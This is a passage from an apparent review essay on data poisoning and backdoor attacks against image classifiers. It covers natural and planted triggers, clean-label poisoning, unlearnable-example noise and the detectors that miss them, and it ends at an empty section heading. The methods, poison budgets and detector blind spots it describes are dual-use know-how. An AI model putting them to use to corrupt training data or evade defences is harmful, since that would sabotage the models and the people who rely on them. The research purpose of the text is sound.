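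Chen and colleagues tried a clean-label version with bird species. The attacker had 20 photographs of a species and altered 1% of CIFAR-10, and the researchers tested the model on other photographs of that species. The attack succeeded on 71.24% of them with a ResNet-18 and on 50.70% to 65.26% with three other architectures. Different birds of one species in different poses vary more than one car does, and the ResNet-18 result is about 19 points lower than for the cars, even though the attacker had twice as many photographs.

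Birds of one species also tend to live in one kind of place, so the poisoned network may have learned to respond partly to a species' usual habitat. If so, the attack should work less well on a gull photographed in a forest than on one by the sea. Chen and colleagues report a single success rate for all the photographs, so their results don't show whether habitat makes a difference.

Subgroups also differ in how easily an attacker can poison them, which is the subject of *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) by Rose, Suya and Evans. Isolating the effect of backgrounds would require comparing subgroups that contain the same kinds of object in different settings. Otherwise the objects could explain the difference, as they can for class pairs.

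### An experiment that would isolate the background

Testing the hypothesis requires two training sets with the same objects but different backgrounds. A researcher could cut planes and frogs out of their photographs and paste them onto pictures of sky and grass. In the first set, half of each class would appear on sky and half on grass, so the classes would share backgrounds. In the second, 95% of the planes would appear on sky and 95% of the frogs on grass. Each set would have as many sky backgrounds as grass ones, and pasting would leave the same kinds of traces in both.

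The targets would be the same test planes on sky each time. For the poisons, the researcher would use the same frogs throughout, pasted onto sky in one version and grass in the other. This gives four conditions, which separate two explanations that are easy to confuse:

| | Poisoned frogs on sky | Poisoned frogs on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Planes and frogs share backgrounds | Poisons match the target, and sky does not favour plane over frog | Poisons do not match the target, and sky does not favour plane over frog |
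| Planes and frogs have different backgrounds | Poisons match the target, but sky favours plane | Poisons do not match the target, and sky favours plane |

If poisons work better when they look like the target, attacks in the left column should need fewer poisons. If the attack is easier because the sky no longer helps the network recognise planes, attacks in the top row should need fewer. The original hypothesis predicts both. If all four conditions need the same number, backgrounds probably don't explain why some pairs are easier to poison, at least for this attack.

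The researcher should vary the poison budget, for example from 0.05% to 0.5%, and estimate how much poison the attack needs in each condition to succeed 50% of the time. At a fixed budget of 1%, the attack might succeed so often that the conditions look alike. If the second training set has 5,000 frogs, only 250 of them are on sky, which limits the budget to 0.5% of a 50,000-image dataset. Repeating the experiment with sky and grass swapped would show whether one background is easier to imitate.

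It would also be worth measuring EPA in each condition without selecting targets to make it equal. Planes on sky will probably have a higher EPA in the second training set, because their background helps the network recognise them. That may be one way the background protects them, so selecting planes with equal EPA would remove part of the effect.

Such an experiment needs many targets. In Xu and colleagues' results for planes, success rates had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points across images. If results for the same plane in two conditions were unrelated, the difference between the conditions would have a standard error of about 25 points with five planes, the number of targets per class in the MetaPoison study. With 128 planes, the standard error would be about 5 points, small enough to detect a difference of 10 points. Four conditions would then require 512 attacks at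 each budget. Xu and colleagues' attacks on networks trained from scratch took up to 100 minutes each, so 512 attacks could take up to about 850 hours on one graphics processor.

A quicker first step would be to paste 1,000 planes onto both sky and grass backgrounds and calculate *d* for all nine wrong labels on a clean network. At the 1.3 seconds per image that Xu and colleagues report, this would take about 45 minutes. If moving a plane from sky to grass sharply reduces *d* for frog but barely changes it for bird, the full experiment looks worthwhile. A null result would be weaker evidence, because *d* did so poorly on horses.

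## Can a feature already in the dataset serve as a backdoor trigger?

A backdoor trigger is usually artificial, such as a small patch that the attacker stamps onto an image. An ordinary feature of photographs, such as a fence in front of a zoo animal, could also serve as a trigger and attract less attention.

An attacker could poison the training data by adding or relabelling images so that the model learns to connect an existing feature with a chosen label. Alternatively, the attacker could leave the data alone and look for a feature that the model already connects with that label, known as a natural backdoor. Both methods have worked in experiments, but mostly with objects, parts of objects or small patterns of pixels. There is much less evidence about scenery.

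### Relabelling photographs of everyday objects

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, looked for triggers that are real objects, which an attacker can place next to something instead of editing the photograph. Taking enough photographs to study these triggers is slow, and one earlier dataset of about 3,000 pictures took months. The researchers therefore searched for objects that already appear next to many others in ImageNet and in Open Images, a collection of about 1.7 million photographs with every object labeled.

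Pencils, for example, might appear in photographs of desks, notebooks and glasses. If an attacker relabels all of those photographs as "lamp", a model trained on them may learn that a pencil means "lamp", whatever else is in the picture. A good trigger has to appear with many other classes, and often enough with each of them. Wenger and colleagues found candidates in five steps:

1. Draw a graph with one point for each class. Link two classes if they appear together in a photograph, and give the link a weight equal to the number of such photographs.
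2. Score how central each class is. The simplest score counts a class's links. Another, called betweenness, counts how often the class lies on the shortest path between two others.
3. Take a central class as the trigger, and keep only the classes directly linked to it.
4. Ignore weak links, with a weight below 15. From the remaining graph, choose as many classes as possible such that no two of them are linked. Finding the largest such set is too slow, so an approximate method has to do.
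5. Give the photographs that show the trigger with one of these classes the attacker's label. Add correctly labelled photographs of the same classes without the trigger, and train a model on both.

The restriction in step 4 keeps the model from learning the wrong trigger. Suppose the trigger is a houseplant, which appears with sofas, cushions and bicycles. Many of the relabelled photographs of sofas would also contain cushions, so the model might connect cushions with the attacker's label. The method would therefore keep bicycles and only one of sofas and cushions.

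Wenger and colleagues considered only triggers that appeared with at least five classes, each with 200 clean photographs and 50 to relabel. Many triggers in both datasets met these requirements. The table gives average results, in per cent, for the three most central triggers in Open Images, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training data | Accuracy without the trigger | Images with the trigger that get the attacker's label |
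|---|---|---|
| No relabelled images | 79 | 0 |
| Relabelled, with linked classes allowed | 58 | 63 |
| Relabelled, with linked classes excluded | 72 | 68 |

The backdoor worked on about two-thirds of the images, although the trigger varied in shape, colour and position from one photograph to the next. The success rate was 84% in an earlier hand-made dataset that used a brightly coloured sticker as the trigger. The new backdoor also lowered ordinary accuracy by seven points, which a developer might notice. The attacker poisoned a fifth of the training images, whereas most of the targeted attacks described earlier needed 1% or less. The attack was also easier because none of the correctly labelled photographs contained the trigger, so the training set had no counterexamples to the false rule.

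### Are these triggers backgrounds?

The table lists the triggers that Wenger and colleagues found with the betweenness score. Most are background in the broad sense of everything outside the labelled object, but few come close to being a setting, such as sky or grass.

| Dataset | Trigger | Some classes it appears with | What it usually is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | Wheel | Airplane, train, wheelchair, ambulance | Part of the labelled object |
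| Open Images | Jeans | Guitar, motorcycle, skateboard, horse | Clothing on someone near the object |
| Open Images | Chair | Book, lamp, tent, swimming pool | Another object nearby |
| ImageNet | Jeans | Moped, Siberian husky, photocopier | Clothing on someone near the object |
| ImageNet | Chain-link fence | Tiger, wallaby, toucan, baseball player | Close to scenery |
| ImageNet | Doormat | Golden retriever, guinea pig, loafer | Close to scenery |

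The fence is the best example of a shared background. It appears in front of many zoo animals, so it does not help a model tell a tiger from a wallaby until an attacker relabels the pictures. But the 68% success rate comes from the wheel, the jeans and the chair, so it does not show how well the fence would work as a trigger.

A very common background would probably make a poor trigger of this kind. Suppose the invented dataset of planes, birds and frogs has 5,000 photographs of each. Sky then appears behind 4,000 planes, 2,500 birds and 100 frogs. If an attacker relabels 500 of those planes as frogs, only 600 of the 6,600 photographs with sky, or 9%, are labeled "frog". The model learns from the other 6,000 to associate sky with planes or birds. But if a background appears in only 50 photographs, the attacker could relabel them all.

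A sky trigger would activate the backdoor by accident whenever someone photographed a plane. Wenger and colleagues rejected triggers such as hands and eyes for this reason. The ideal background for an attacker is therefore rare in ordinary use but easy to arrange.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) uses ordinary image features as triggers and calls them "semantic backdoors". In one experiment, the attack made a model label cars as birds when they stood in front of a wall with vertical stripes. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a central server. An attacker who controls a participant has the unusual power to manipulate those changes as well as the training images, so the experiment provides little evidence about what relabelled images could do on their own.

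### A trigger with correct labels

Relabelling leaves evidence, because anyone who looks at the picture can see that a tiger is not a pickup truck. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, avoided this by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and leaving the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to predict a cat when the researchers added a hat to an image from another class. This is a clean-label backdoor, because the altered pictures still show cats and are still labelled as cats.

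An attacker could presumably do the same with scenery, for instance by putting snow behind some of the cats. The dataset would then contain a spurious background correlation much like the one in Waterbirds, except that an attacker would have added it.

A backdoor is usually weaker when the poisoned images are correctly labelled, because the model can recognise the object without the trigger. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, which used artificial triggers rather than existing features, poisoning 1.5% of the training images and changing their labels reduced accuracy on test images with the trigger to 19.9% in one attack and 49.6% in another. With correct labels and the same share of poisoned images, accuracy fell only to 75.6%, compared with about 87% on clean images.

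### Triggers in models that nobody poisoned

Tao, Cheng and colleagues argue in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024) that attackers may not need to poison the training data. They say a model has a backdoor, whether or not anyone planted it, if it is accurate on ordinary images but one fixed change makes it give most images the attacker's label, while a person would still classify them correctly. They first reported these results in a 2022 preprint, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*.

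To search for a small patch that works as a trigger, they replaced an image *x* with

(1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *δ*.

Here *m* is a mask with values between 0 and 1, *δ* is a pattern of pixels, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. The search adjusts *m* and *δ* until the model gives the attacker's label to as many sample images as possible, with a penalty that keeps the patch small. The attacker needs access to the model and at most a few hundred images.

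Searches of this kind, for patches and other triggers, found 315 natural backdoors in 54 models from public sources (40 image classifiers and 14 text models). In one example, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made an ordinary VGG16 network give the attacker's label to 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%.

They also tested 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The best patch for each network fooled it on 88% of images on average, and a style change to the whole picture, like a photo filter, fooled it on 68%. A trigger that could replace half of the image succeeded almost every time, which is unsurprising because the resulting picture is half one class and half another.

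These triggers, like the optimised backgrounds of Malik and colleagues, need not match anything in the training photographs. Tao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the composition of the dataset is the main cause, because the triggers often work on other models trained on the same data. They trained three networks on different random selections of 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and made a trigger for each. Each trigger succeeded between 81% and 96% of the time on the two networks it was not made for.

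This is good evidence that the triggers are not quirks of a single network. It is weaker evidence about the dataset, since any two of these selections share about four-fifths of their images and the networks all learn the same ten classes. A better test would use networks trained on photographs of the same classes from a different source.

The three triggers consisted mostly of blue pixels, but Tao and colleagues do not link the colour to sky, water or any other background. If they used the same classes as in their preceding experiment, with dog as the source and cat as the target, the usual surroundings of cats would not explain the blue.

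### Do real image features work as triggers?

One way to make a natural trigger more like a real feature is to use only pixels from an unaltered image. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, chose an image as a "canvas" and searched for the pixels in it that best predicted a given class. They copied these pixels onto images of other classes and adjusted the mask *m* to minimise

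−log *f*<sub>y</sub>(*x̃*) + *α*‖*m*‖₁/*n*,

where *x̃* is the mixed image, *f*<sub>y</sub> is the probability the network gives to the wanted class *y*, and *n* is the size of the image. The second term favours masks that select few pixels, and *α* sets how much this matters. The search can choose which pixels to keep but cannot change their colours.

They did this for all ten CIFAR-10 classes and 50 ImageNet classes, usually with a canvas that the network confidently classified as the target class. When a pattern covering 5% of the image was added to other images, the network assigned them to the target class about 60% as often as it correctly classified that class's own images. So in a network trained on clean data, a small part of one photograph can act as a trigger when added to many others.

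These patterns are mostly shapes that resemble the object, with some of its colour and texture. Several repeat the object, such as acorns in different places. The patterns therefore look more like core features than backgrounds. But the method could still produce some artificial patterns. On a plain white canvas, for example, the search could create a shape by choosing where to put white pixels.

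Khaddaj and colleagues give a simpler example, in which adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". A person asked to name the main object would not be fooled, so both features meet the definition of a natural backdoor. However, both are core features of their classes rather than part of the background.

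The most effective insect background in Xiao and colleagues' tests comes closest to a natural trigger made of scenery. It fooled a network on 52% of objects, compared with 93.82% for the VGG16 patch, and it fills far more of the picture, but nobody optimised its pixels.

Like any background swap, this works best between classes whose backgrounds differ. An attacker who relabels images instead needs a background with no strong link to any class, because the clean images would keep reinforcing that link. The fence meets this requirement because many classes share it. Shared backgrounds may therefore be more useful for planting a backdoor than for finding one, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

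### Triggers made from the statistics of the dataset

Tao and colleagues used a model to search for triggers, so the triggers they found may reflect the model as much as its training data. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet without a model for patterns that were strongly linked to particular labels. They used statistical controls to exclude chance correlations, then tested whether adding the patterns to images changed a model's predictions.

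The simplest such pattern would be the average image of one class minus the average image of all the others. For planes, it would probably be bluish, since so many planes appear against sky. Adding it to a picture of a frog would make the picture slightly more like a typical plane photograph. The paper uses a different method, but this example shows how a common background could end up in such a pattern without anyone looking for backgrounds.

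Mandal and colleagues report that their patterns changed predictions in the intended direction, and more selectively than general image damage such as noise. The patterns had not been fitted to a particular model, yet they also worked on models with different architectures, as one would expect if the effect comes from the dataset.

How dangerous this is depends on whether the attacker's label becomes the model's top prediction or only ranks higher than before. According to a third-party summary of Mandal and colleagues' paper, posted on the document-sharing site DocShare, the label enters the model's top few predictions but does not consistently rank first. If that is right, these patterns are weaker than an ordinary backdoor, but they could still matter in a system that acts on several of the model's top predictions, or as a starting point for a stronger attack.

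A correlation between pixels and labels may come from the object, the background, the camera or image processing, so the patterns may not be backgrounds. To measure how much comes from the background, researchers could remove the objects, recalculate the patterns from the remaining pixels and test them again.

### Can a detector tell a planted trigger from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defense cannot distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature already in the dataset unless it makes assumptions about the data or the attack. Statisticians can detect contaminated data when they know roughly what clean data look like, for instance that the values follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. If a dataset contains cats in hats, or cats against a particular background, no one can tell from the images and labels alone whether an attacker added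 them or they were already there.

Khaddaj and colleagues support this claim with examples rather than a formal proof of impossibility. They also examine existing defences and describe what each kind assumes.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned images form a separate group in the network's internal representation | The attacker knows about the defence and designs the poison to blend in |
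| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The trigger is something like a hat |
| Poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones | The poisoned images have correct labels |
| The features needed for good accuracy all appear in more images than the attacker controls | Some of the useful features are rare |

A background trigger would be particularly hard to catch with defences designed to find small triggers, because scenery can fill most of the picture. Wenger and colleagues' results suggest that such defences struggle even with everyday objects as triggers. Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small pattern that forces one label, identified the attacker's label in only 16% of their models. SentiNet, which checks which parts of an image a model responds to, flagged about 57% of the poisoned images.

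Conversely, a developer can mistake a working trigger for a sign of poisoning. Tao and colleagues ran three existing scanners on their clean models and found 24, 53 and 65 triggers. These triggers worked, so the scanners reported them correctly, but the models had not been poisoned.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that backdoor triggers are indistinguishable from natural features without information beyond the images and labels. This argument is most convincing for clean-label backdoors. If an attacker relabels images, a detector can use knowledge of what tigers and pickup trucks look like to spot the wrong labels, though Wenger and colleagues doubt that people could do this by hand for millions of pictures. A developer may also know where the images came from. Five hundred pictures of cats in hats are more suspicious if they come from a single new website than if they come from hundreds of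 sources. Using this extra information is consistent with the argument, but it may make backdoors easier to detect in practice than "indistinguishable" suggests.

A trigger can be dangerous whether or not somebody planted it, as when a striped wall makes a model classify an image as a bird. Mandal and colleagues therefore recommend that people who check datasets for spurious features treat those features as possible means of attack as well as sources of bias.

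### Looking for the strongest feature

Since every detector needs an assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They reason that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

They define a feature *φ* as anything that is either present in an image or absent. Let *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*k*) be the average margin by which a model favours the given label on images with the feature, after training on exactly *k* other images that have it. For poisoned images, the given label is the one in the poisoned dataset. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

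*s*<sub>φ</sub>(*k*) = *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*k* + 1) − *g*<sub>φ</sub>(*k*).

The assumption is that if *p* training images contain the trigger, the trigger's strength at *αp* examples exceeds that of every other feature found in *p* images by at least some positive amount. Here *α* is the share of the dataset used to train each network in the test, usually one half.

Measuring strength directly would require knowing which feature to look for. The detector gets around this by estimating how each training image affects the prediction for every other one:

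1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For each image *z*, fit a set of weights so that the average margin on *z* is approximately the sum of the weights of the images used in training. A large weight means that training on one image strongly favours the given label on the other.
3. Search for a group of images that strongly support one another's labels, as pictures with the same trigger should. An exact search is too slow, so the detector starts from 1,000 random groups of each size and improves them by swapping images.
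4. Give a high score to images that often end up in these groups, remove the top 10% and train a new model on the rest.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that an exact version of the search finds all the poisoned images if the assumption holds and the weights are accurate enough. They tested the approximate version against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76% before the defence and between 83% and 85% after it. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

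The existing method Inverse Self-Paced Learning gave higher accuracy on triggered images than the new detector in six of the eight cases, and it lost less accuracy on clean images. The new detector did better against the two simplest clean-label attacks, especially one where the older method reached only 71%. The new detector also requires training 100,000 networks, which is a lot of computation for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

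All eight attacks used planted triggers, so the tests do not show how the detector handles natural ones. It removes the highest-scoring images even from a clean dataset, where the strongest feature might be useful. Khaddaj and colleagues say that adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, which makes the breed a strong feature by their definition. The detector could therefore flag uncommon but legitimate images as poison, as could other defences that discard unusual samples.

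Common backgrounds present the reverse problem, because a model can depend heavily on a feature that the paper counts as weak. The paper calls features such as sky and grass weak because one more picture with either should hardly change the model. In one of the eight tests, 5% of the images carried the trigger and a changed label, and accuracy on triggered images fell to 13%. Yet the trigger's measured strength was almost zero, because half of the training set already contained enough examples to teach it and more made no difference. The trigger stood out only when the researchers trained networks on just 30% of the data.

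This adjustment would probably not be enough for sky behind planes. In the invented dataset, 30% of the training images would still include about 1,200 planes in the sky, far more than a network needs to learn the connection. A detector that looks for strong features would miss this connection, even if the model labelled nearly everything in the sky as a plane. Swapping backgrounds would reveal the dependence, but not whether an attacker had caused it.

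## How few training images does it take to plant a shortcut?

A network can learn to connect a conspicuous pattern with a class from one to three training images. Making it rely on the pattern instead of the object takes far more images. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the pattern had to appear in more than 90% of the training images, or in all the images of the class under attack.

### Patterns in one to three images

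Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, cite a classifier whose training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to other images with pink backgrounds.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, MNIST and a dataset of clothing pictures, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They chose one class, added the same pattern to a few of its images and left the labels unchanged. The patterns included small patches and random noise covering the whole picture, both at several strengths.

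They measured the effect with a spurious score, the share of test images *x* for which

*f*<sub>c</sub>(*x* + *p*) − *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) > 1/*K*.

Here *p* is the pattern, *f*<sub>c</sub> is the probability the network gives to the chosen class, and *K* is the number of classes. With ten classes, an image counts if the pattern raises that probability by more than 10 percentage points.

With the strongest noise, the score rose significantly between zero and three patterned training images for both classes tested in each dataset. Three images are 0.006% of the CIFAR-10 training set. But a 10-point rise may not change the predicted label, and accuracy on test images with the pattern started to fall further only at around 10 to 100 patterned training images. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

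Networks learned patterns with larger l2 norms more readily. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pattern's norm and its average spurious score was 0.98. Average norms ranged from 0.84 for the faintest patch to 23.2 for the strongest noise. That noise would be easily visible, since changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a norm of only about 1.7. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks also learn a pattern more easily when it is spread over many pixels. But on CIFAR-10 every noise pattern had a larger norm than every patch, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of spread from the effect of norm.

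In a linear model, the effect of a planted pattern *p* grows with the square of its size, ‖*p*‖. A training step on an image *x* + *p* changes the weights by *η* · *e* · (*x* + *p*), where *η* is the step size and *e* is the prediction error. The pattern's own contribution to the model's later response to *p* is therefore *η* · *e* · ‖*p*‖². For the same error, one image with the strongest noise has about 760 times the effect of one with the faintest patch.

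The type of network matters too. Simple fully connected networks learned the strongest patch from fewer than 100 images, while ResNets and VGG16 hardly learned it. A convolutional network with 312,202 parameters was less affected than a fully connected one with 203,530, so more parameters did not always make a network more vulnerable.

### A few images with an unusual setting

The same researchers ran a test with real settings, using NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object photographed in six contexts, such as autumn, grass and water. They removed every training image with one context, then put back a few from a single class. For example, airplanes might be the only objects the network saw in autumn. They counted how many times the network misclassified test images of other objects in that context as the chosen class.

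Ten images, less than 0.02% of the training set, caused a significant increase in five of nine trials. With 100 images, the increase was significant in every trial that used grass or dim lighting. These trials resemble planting a background more closely than trials with any noise pattern do, but their conditions favoured the shortcut. The network had already trained on ImageNet, so it could probably recognise the contexts, and no other training image contradicted the shortcut.

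As with the relabelled triggers discussed earlier, a common setting such as grass or sky would come with thousands of counterexamples.

Such a shortcut can remain in a model after the images that caused it are removed. Yang and colleagues removed the images with the strongest noise and trained for another 70 passes through the rest of the data, but the spurious scores stayed about the same. A developer who finds a few bad images after training may therefore have to retrain the model from scratch.

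### Spare capacity

A network with more capacity than it needs to fit ordinary images can use the excess to fit unusual ones. If a few images share a feature that appears nowhere else, the network can learn to associate that feature with a label without changing its predictions for the other images.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, formalized this idea as memorization capacity for problems with two classes. The capacity depends on the set of possible classifiers, the correct classifier and the distribution of ordinary images. It is the largest number *k* of non-overlapping groups of inputs such that, for each of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> ways of giving every group one of the two labels, some classifier in the set assigns those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on ordinary images with probability 1.

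Suppose each image consists of two numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. The first is +1 if the object is a plane and −1 if it is a bird. The second is 0 in every clean image. A linear classifier predicts "plane" when *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> is positive. An attacker takes some bird images, changes *x*<sub>2</sub> to 1 and labels them "plane".

| Image | Numbers | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 2) |
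|---|---|---|---|
| Clean plane | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Clean bird | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Bird with the trigger | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

Both sets of weights classify the clean images correctly, but only the weights (1, 2) also fit the poisoned ones. Training to zero error will therefore produce a classifier with the backdoor. The clean images use only one of the two dimensions, so the attacker can use the other. More generally, if clean images occupy *s* of *d* dimensions and the two classes are separated by a margin, the memorization capacity of linear classifiers is at least *d* − *s*.

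Now suppose the second number stands for sky, and both planes and birds often have the value 1. The attacker's bird is then identical to an ordinary bird in the sky, so no classifier can give the two different labels. A rare background, like the pink behind Blair, provides a spare dimension that a background common in both classes does not.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if the capacity is at least one for the groups of images that the available triggers create, and cannot succeed if it is zero. The sufficient number of poisoned images grows with

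(*V* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*,

where *V* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are, *ε* is the attacker's acceptable failure rate on images with the trigger, and *δ* is the chance that the whole attack fails because of an unlucky sample. The number of clean images does not appear. If the victim collects ten times as much clean data, the attacker needs no more poison, so the required poison budget falls to a tenth.

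The theorem helps explain why a tiny percentage can be enough, but it does not predict the results of Yang and colleagues. It assumes that the poisoned images are mislabelled and that the learner fits every training image, while their patterned images had correct labels. *V* is also so large for a large neural network that the formula would give a number far higher than three images.

### Faint patterns in every image

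Availability attacks add an imperceptible pattern to as many training images as possible. Researchers often present them as protection for people who post photographs online. These people alter their pictures before posting them, so that a company that collects them without permission cannot train a useful model on them.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise for this purpose. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who made MetaPoison.) Unlike an evasion attack, this method looks for a small change that reduces the loss:

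min<sub>θ</sub> min<sub>δ</sub> (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*<sub>i</sub> + *δ*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>), with ‖*δ*<sub>i</sub>‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ 8/255.

The method trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the noise to make the correct labels easier to predict, and repeats until the network makes almost no errors. A victim's model later trained on these images can reach a low loss by using the noise, without learning much about the object. Clean test images do not contain the noise, so the model fails on them.

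The test accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 94.8% to 19.9% when each CIFAR-10 training image had its own noise, and from 95.0% to 16.4% when all the images in a class shared one pattern. The images kept their correct labels.

The effect almost disappears if the victim also has clean images. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 when a random share of the CIFAR-10 training images contains per-image noise.

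| Share of images with noise | Accuracy, trained on all images (%) | Accuracy, trained on the clean images only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| 40% | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| 60% | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| 80% | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| 100% | 19.9 | – |

With noise in 80% of the images, the network still learned to recognise the objects from the 10,000 clean ones. The noisy images remained nearly useless to the victim as training data.

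An attacker targeting one class does not need to alter the whole dataset. When Huang and colleagues added per-class noise to all the training images of birds, the network misclassified almost every clean test bird but did about as well as before on the other classes. In a face recognition test, they used noise to protect 50 of 10,575 people. The model recognised 16% of the clean pictures of those people and 86% of the pictures of everyone else. The share of the class that is altered therefore seems to matter more than the share of the dataset. A few clean pictures from another source might weaken the protection.

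### The test of linear separability

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked why several different attacks of this kind all work. They subtracted each clean image from its altered version, gave the remaining pattern the image's label, and trained a linear classifier on the patterns alone. The patterns are linearly separable if the classifier can label them all correctly using only weighted sums of pixel values.

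The linear classifier reached 100% training accuracy on four types of pattern, including error-minimising noise, and 91.5% on a fifth. It reached only 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images. It would be very unlikely to fit the labels of 50,000 patterns, each with 3,072 colour values, this well by chance.

This shows that the patterns were simple, but not that their simplicity caused the damage. To test this, Yu and colleagues made simple patterns without using a network or photographs. They gave each class its own corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around it, and turned each coordinate into a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with these faint blocks added scored 13.5% on clean images. Making the patterns took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

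They compare these patterns to the grass behind cows, but grass is a less reliable cue. The patterns appeared in every image and always indicated the correct class.

Later work found an exception to the rule that this kind of noise is linearly separable. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues computed each pixel of the noise as a weighted sum of its neighbours, using different weights for each class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 11.75% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. The same group repeated the linear test in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), and a linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of these patterns, compared with 53.9% of the clean images.

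The patterns are still simple for a convolutional network, which can recognise relationships between neighbouring pixels with a few small filters. Whether a shortcut is easy to learn therefore depends on the network as well as the pattern. Linear patterns are still popular, though, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) constructs them using only linear classifiers.

### Do fast-learned poisons do more damage?

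A network may learn about the objects before it starts to rely on the planted pattern. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) therefore tracked accuracy throughout training. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 passes. They measured learning speed by the first pass after which the training loss was below 0.5, and damage by the network's peak accuracy on clean test images.

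Poisons with a faster fall in training loss generally had a lower peak accuracy. The table shows six of the 25.

| Poison | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four faint coloured squares, chosen per class | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| Error-minimising noise per class | 33.2 | 19.2 |
| Error-minimising noise per image | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Noise from a strong evasion attack | 57.3 | 8.2 |
| Random noise per class | 66.6 | 11.6 |
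| One faint colour over the whole image, chosen per class | 75.8 | 74.8 |

A victim who keeps a clean validation set can stop training when validation accuracy peaks. With the noise from the evasion attack, stopping after the eighth pass would leave a model with 57.3% accuracy, although accuracy is much lower by the end of training. The researchers used the original code for the per-image error-minimising noise, but it was also less effective than in the original study, with a final accuracy of 32.8% instead of 19.9%.

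Training loss falls faster on the more damaging poisons, but this correlation does not show that speed causes the damage. When a poison fails, the network has to learn what the objects look like, which takes longer than learning a simple pattern. Training loss may therefore fall slowly because the poison is weak. Three of the 25 poisons left final accuracy at 80% or more, so this could explain part of the trend. A better test would measure how quickly a network learns each pattern without any photographs, then check whether that speed predicts the damage.

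The single-colour poison most resembles a shared background, and it did little harm. Each of its three colour channels could take only two values, giving eight possible colours for ten classes. Some classes had to share a colour, so the tint alone could not identify every class. Photographs also vary naturally in brightness and colour, which may hide a faint tint. In the linear theory of Yang and colleagues, a pattern is easier to learn when it is large compared with the ordinary variation in the same direction.

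### Ways to remove the pattern

Random changes to the training images can destroy a planted pattern. When Yu and colleagues used independent pixel values instead of 8-by-8 blocks, random crops and flips were enough to keep test accuracy high. Per-class random noise also fails against Cutout, CutMix and Mixup, which cover part of a picture, replace part of it with part of another, or blend two pictures. The autoregressive noise remained largely effective against all three.

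The best of four augmentation methods raised accuracy to only 58.5% against error-minimising noise. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better, raising accuracy to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) therefore introduces noise designed to keep the loss low during adversarial training too.

If every image in a class has the same pattern, a developer can also remove it directly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on the poisoned images, then subtracted from each image the part that lay along the classifier's weights. Many patterns are also easier to notice because they are simple. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that a linear network could fit only 46.53% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, so a nearly perfect fit is a reason to suspect poisoning.

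Patterns that appear in only a few images need different remedies, because the developer may not know what to look for. Yang and colleagues found that adding noise to the inputs or using weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the spurious score but did not remove the effect completely.

A planted background might be harder to remove than these faint patterns, because a background such as sky is still recognizable after cropping, flipping or adding a little noise.

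### When a natural background already predicts the label

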